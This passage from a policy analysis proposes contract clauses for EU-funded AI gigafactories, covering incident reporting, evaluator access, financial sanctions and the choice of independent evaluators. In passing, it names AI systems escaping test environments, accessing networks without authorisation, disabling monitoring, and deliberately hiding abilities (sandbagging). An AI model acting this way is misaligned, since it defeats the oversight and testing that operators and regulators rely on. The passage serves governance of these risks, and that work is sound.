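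The clause is weakest at the end of a run, when EuroHPC has no blocks left to withhold. EuroHPC could then withhold some of the hours the developer wants for running the model afterwards, or refuse the developer's next application.

### A clause on incidents

> The developer and the operator must each report the following events to the incident office within 72 hours of learning of them, even if nobody was harmed:
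>
> - an AI system uses a network, account or machine without its developer's authorisation;
> - an unauthorised person or an AI system copies model weights or gains access to them;
> - an AI system disables or bypasses monitoring or another safeguard;
> - a model shows, outside a scheduled test, an ability at a danger level in its test plan.
>
> They must send a first analysis within 30 days and a final one within three months. EuroHPC may suspend the job concerned while the danger lasts. It may not otherwise cut hours or payments because of an event reported on time, unless whoever reported it caused it deliberately or disregarded an obvious and serious risk. A developer that conceals an event loses all its remaining hours and cannot apply again for three years. An operator that conceals one loses a quarter of its next payment.

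Under this definition, an agent's escape from its test environment would be reportable even if the agent only read one public web page. A chatbot's wrong answer would not be reportable, nor would a model's break-in to a practice network during a planned test, which belongs in the test results. Blocked attempts are harder to classify. If a firewall stops an agent from reaching the internet, no unauthorised access has happened, but repeated attempts are a warning. The office could ask for a monthly count of blocked attempts and investigate any sudden rise.

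The deadlines and the protection come from civil aviation, where investigators learn much from crews who report their own mistakes. Under EU Regulation 376/2014, airlines and other organisations must report serious occurrences to the authority within 72 hours, send a first analysis within 30 days and normally finish the analysis within three months. Outside criminal law, governments may not normally take action over an inadvertent breach that they learned about only from such a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a manifest and severe disregard of an obvious risk.

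In the United States, reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System go to NASA instead of the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA has run it since 1976 and removes the names. If a pilot reports an accidental, non-criminal breach within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty. An AI incident office should also be separate from the regulator, because developers would say little to an office that passed everything to the officials who can fine them. Developers would still have to meet the AI Act's reporting duties, but the incident office could accept a copy of a report already sent to the AI Office.

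Removing names from reports would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a few developers would train large models in seven gigafactories, and anyone in the industry could guess which one a report described. Developers would therefore have to rely mainly on the promise not to punish them.

Even with that promise, a developer may prefer not to report an incident. If a suspended job would cost it €3 million in delay, and a hidden incident has a 30 per cent chance of coming to light, concealment is cheaper unless the penalty exceeds €3 million ÷ 0.30 = €10 million. A block of 2 million hours is worth only €4 million, which is why the clause takes away all the remaining hours and bars the developer from applying again. The operator's duty to report also helps, because its network logs may show the same incident. If that raised the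 chance of discovery to 60 per cent, a €5 million penalty would be enough. EuroHPC can also make reporting less costly by keeping suspensions short.

### A clause on access for evaluators

> From the start of training until six months after it last uses public hours, the developer must let the appointed evaluator test any saved copy of the model within 48 hours of a request. The developer must also supply the records of its own tests and a version of the model without the training and filters that make it refuse requests. Testing takes place on machines inside the gigafactory. The evaluator may take away its results, but no weights, code or training data. If the developer does not give access in time, its public hours stop until it does.

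Under the 2022 hosting agreement, EuroHPC must announce site visits at least seven days ahead, which is more than half the length of a 13-day run. The request for a version of the model that does not refuse matters because a thief or a clever user may get past the refusals, so testing only the version that refuses can miss what the model can do.

Developers will worry most about leaks. A model's weights may be the most valuable thing a company owns, and an evaluator will also see its methods and weaknesses. If testing happens inside the building, the weights don't have to be sent anywhere. The contract can bar evaluation staff from working for a competitor for a time. It can also limit what each party learns, so that the operator sees only identity and chip-hours, the evaluator sees the model, and EuroHPC gets the test result with enough detail to act on it.

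Confidential computing may eventually reduce the need for trust. Chips such as the H100 can run a program in a sealed area and issue a signed statement about it, so a developer could prove, without revealing anything else, that it ran a particular evaluation and got a particular result. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and research on checking training runs in this way was less advanced than research on checking finished models.

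A simpler safeguard addresses the risk that the developer hands over a weaker model than the one it trained. Each time the developer saves a copy of the model, it can compute a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes, and immediately send that code to the operator. The evaluator then checks that the file it receives matches the code.

### How much a test result proves

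Evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If a model fails a hacking task in all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence would take about 300 failures without a success. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the model tries its best. Stelling and colleagues mention the danger that a model may deliberately hide its abilities, known as sandbagging.

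Even a company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would score only 39 per cent on risk analysis, the lowest of any area, against 75 per cent for governance. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept.

A contract should therefore specify how thoroughly the model must be tested, as well as what the results must show. It could set a minimum number of attempts per task, list the tools the evaluator may give the model, and require a statement of the highest success rate that the results cannot rule out. A developer would then fail the condition if the testing was inadequate, even if the model did nothing alarming.

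### Sanctions in numbers

A Lot 2 facility that is paid €400 million over 20 quarters receives €20 million a quarter. If EuroHPC and the national buyers withhold 10 per cent of each payment until the evaluator confirms that the operator has met its duties, the operator risks losing €2 million a quarter. An operator that complies receives that €2 million three months late. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the delay costs it €25,000 a quarter, or €500,000 over the contract.

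Whether withholding €2 million deters a breach depends on how much the operator saves and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose that isolating risky experiments and keeping secure logs costs €1.5 million a quarter. An operator that skips this work for one quarter saves money on average unless the chance of discovery is at least 75 per cent. If the holdback is 25 per cent, or €5 million, a 30 per cent chance is enough to remove the gain. The savings grow each quarter, so the holdback should rise if the breach continues.

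| Step | When it applies | Cost to a Lot 2 operator |
|---|---|---|
| Correction plan | Within 10 days of a reported breach | Staff time |
| Loss of the 10 per cent holdback | The breach continues at the end of the quarter | €2 million |
| Loss of a 25 per cent holdback | It continues for a second quarter | €5 million |
| Suspension of the public purchase | It continues for a third quarter, or the operator obstructs an evaluator | Up to €20 million a quarter |
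| Termination | No remedy within 60 days of a final notice | All remaining payments: €240 million after two years |

EuroHPC has used parts of this ladder before. In the 2022 agreement, the host has ten days to answer a formal notice and ten more after a reminder. EuroHPC must then give it another ten days to comment before reducing a payment. If the host fails to remedy a serious breach within 60 days, EuroHPC may end the agreement. A UK government contract for subsidised broadband also included a formal rectification process, with separate rules for ending one part of the work and ending the whole contract.

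The 2022 agreement also sets fixed damages for lateness, equal to a fifth of the cost of the computing time for every hour the breach lasts, up to €1 million a year. If this formula applied to a Lot 2 site's public purchases of about €9,100 an hour, the damages would be about €1,800 an hour and would reach the cap after 23 days. The operator could then continue the breach for the rest of the year without further damages. The cap is just over 1 per cent of the €80 million a year the site would receive.

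Suspending the public purchase may hurt the operator less than the table suggests, since the operator can try to sell the unused hours to someone else. A holdback is harder to escape because the operator has already supplied the time. Termination is also a weaker threat than it was in 2022, when EuroHPC owned the supercomputer and could move it to another host. If EuroHPC terminated a gigafactory contract, it would lose its access while the operator kept the machines. Losing the expansion money, up to €1.6 billion at a Lot 2 site including the national share, would matter more.

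These sums are large enough to make an operator maintain its logs and firewalls, but not to make it confront a major customer. A customer that rents 10,000 chips at €2 an hour pays about €44 million a quarter, and no operator would risk that to save €2 million. The operator's contract with every large customer should therefore give it the right and the duty to suspend a job when the evaluator asks, so that the customer cannot sue the operator for complying.

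Suspension also has to work faster than the other enforcement steps. Under the 2022 procedure, a host that ignored every notice would keep its full payment for at least 30 days, and a 13-day run would be over by then. When a model has escaped or weights are leaking, the operator should stop the job involved at once and leave the customer's other jobs running. To protect the customer, the stopped job could resume after 72 hours unless the evaluator had confirmed the danger.

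### Who should judge

EuroHPC signs the contracts, so it would be the obvious judge of compliance, but both it and the Public Governance Body want the gigafactories to succeed. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists monitoring the "bankability of the operations" among the Public Governance Body's tasks, and a cut in payments would make banks less willing to lend. The outside experts whom EuroHPC hires to assess the bids need experience of data centres, AI technology or finance, but they don't need to know about dangerous abilities in models.

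The EU AI Office should set the minimum standard for tests and receive the results that the AI Act entitles it to, but someone else should carry out the inspections. The Office has the expertise and legal powers over developers, but it is part of the Commission, which sits on EuroHPC's Governing Board. Developers would also be careful about what they told it, because it can use what it learns to open a case under the Act.

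A national AI security institute has professional model testers who already handle secrets. Its weakness is its loyalty to its government, which will not want the institute to stop a flagship project after putting €200 million into a gigafactory. An institute from another country would be more independent, though some governments may not want foreign officials to examine their leading company's model.

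Private auditors are easier to hire in large numbers, but they depend on their clients for income. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. The effect might be smaller in AI, because a safety evaluation is much harder to recheck than a smokestack reading.

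The best arrangement is probably a pool of approved evaluators that includes institutes and private firms. EuroHPC would pay them from a fixed fund, and a lottery would assign them to projects, excluding any institute from the host country and any firm that works for the developer. A second evaluator would repeat a sample of the tests. The evaluator would decide only whether the developer or operator had met the clause, and the contract would set the consequence. The EU's General Court would hear disputes over the contract, as EuroHPC already plans, and the funder would keep the holdback until the Court ruled.

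A pool also needs enough specialists, who are scarce, so EuroHPC could start with the largest projects and lower the size threshold as the pool grows.

### Sparing small users

The full set of duties would be excessive for most users, since one outside evaluation can cost more than their whole subsidy. Heim and colleagues suggest waiving safety rules for customers who use little compute, and measuring use in chip-hours makes such a waiver easy to administer.

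| Hours in 12 months | Value at €2 an hour | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Under €200,000 | Proof of identity and a one-page description of the project |
| 100,000 to 1 million | €200,000 to €2 million | The same, plus incident reports |
| Over 1 million | Over €2 million | All three clauses |

A few small projects still need a closer look because of their subject, such as models trained on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. One question on the application form would identify most of these projects when applicants answer honestly, and a specialist could then read the project plan.

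Testing would still be expensive for projects just above the top threshold. For a start-up with 1.2 million hours worth €2.4 million, a €500,000 evaluation would take about a fifth of the subsidy. If the funders paid for 20 such evaluations a year, this would cost €10 million, or 2.5 per cent of the €400 million a year they plan to spend on first-phase computing time at the seven sites.
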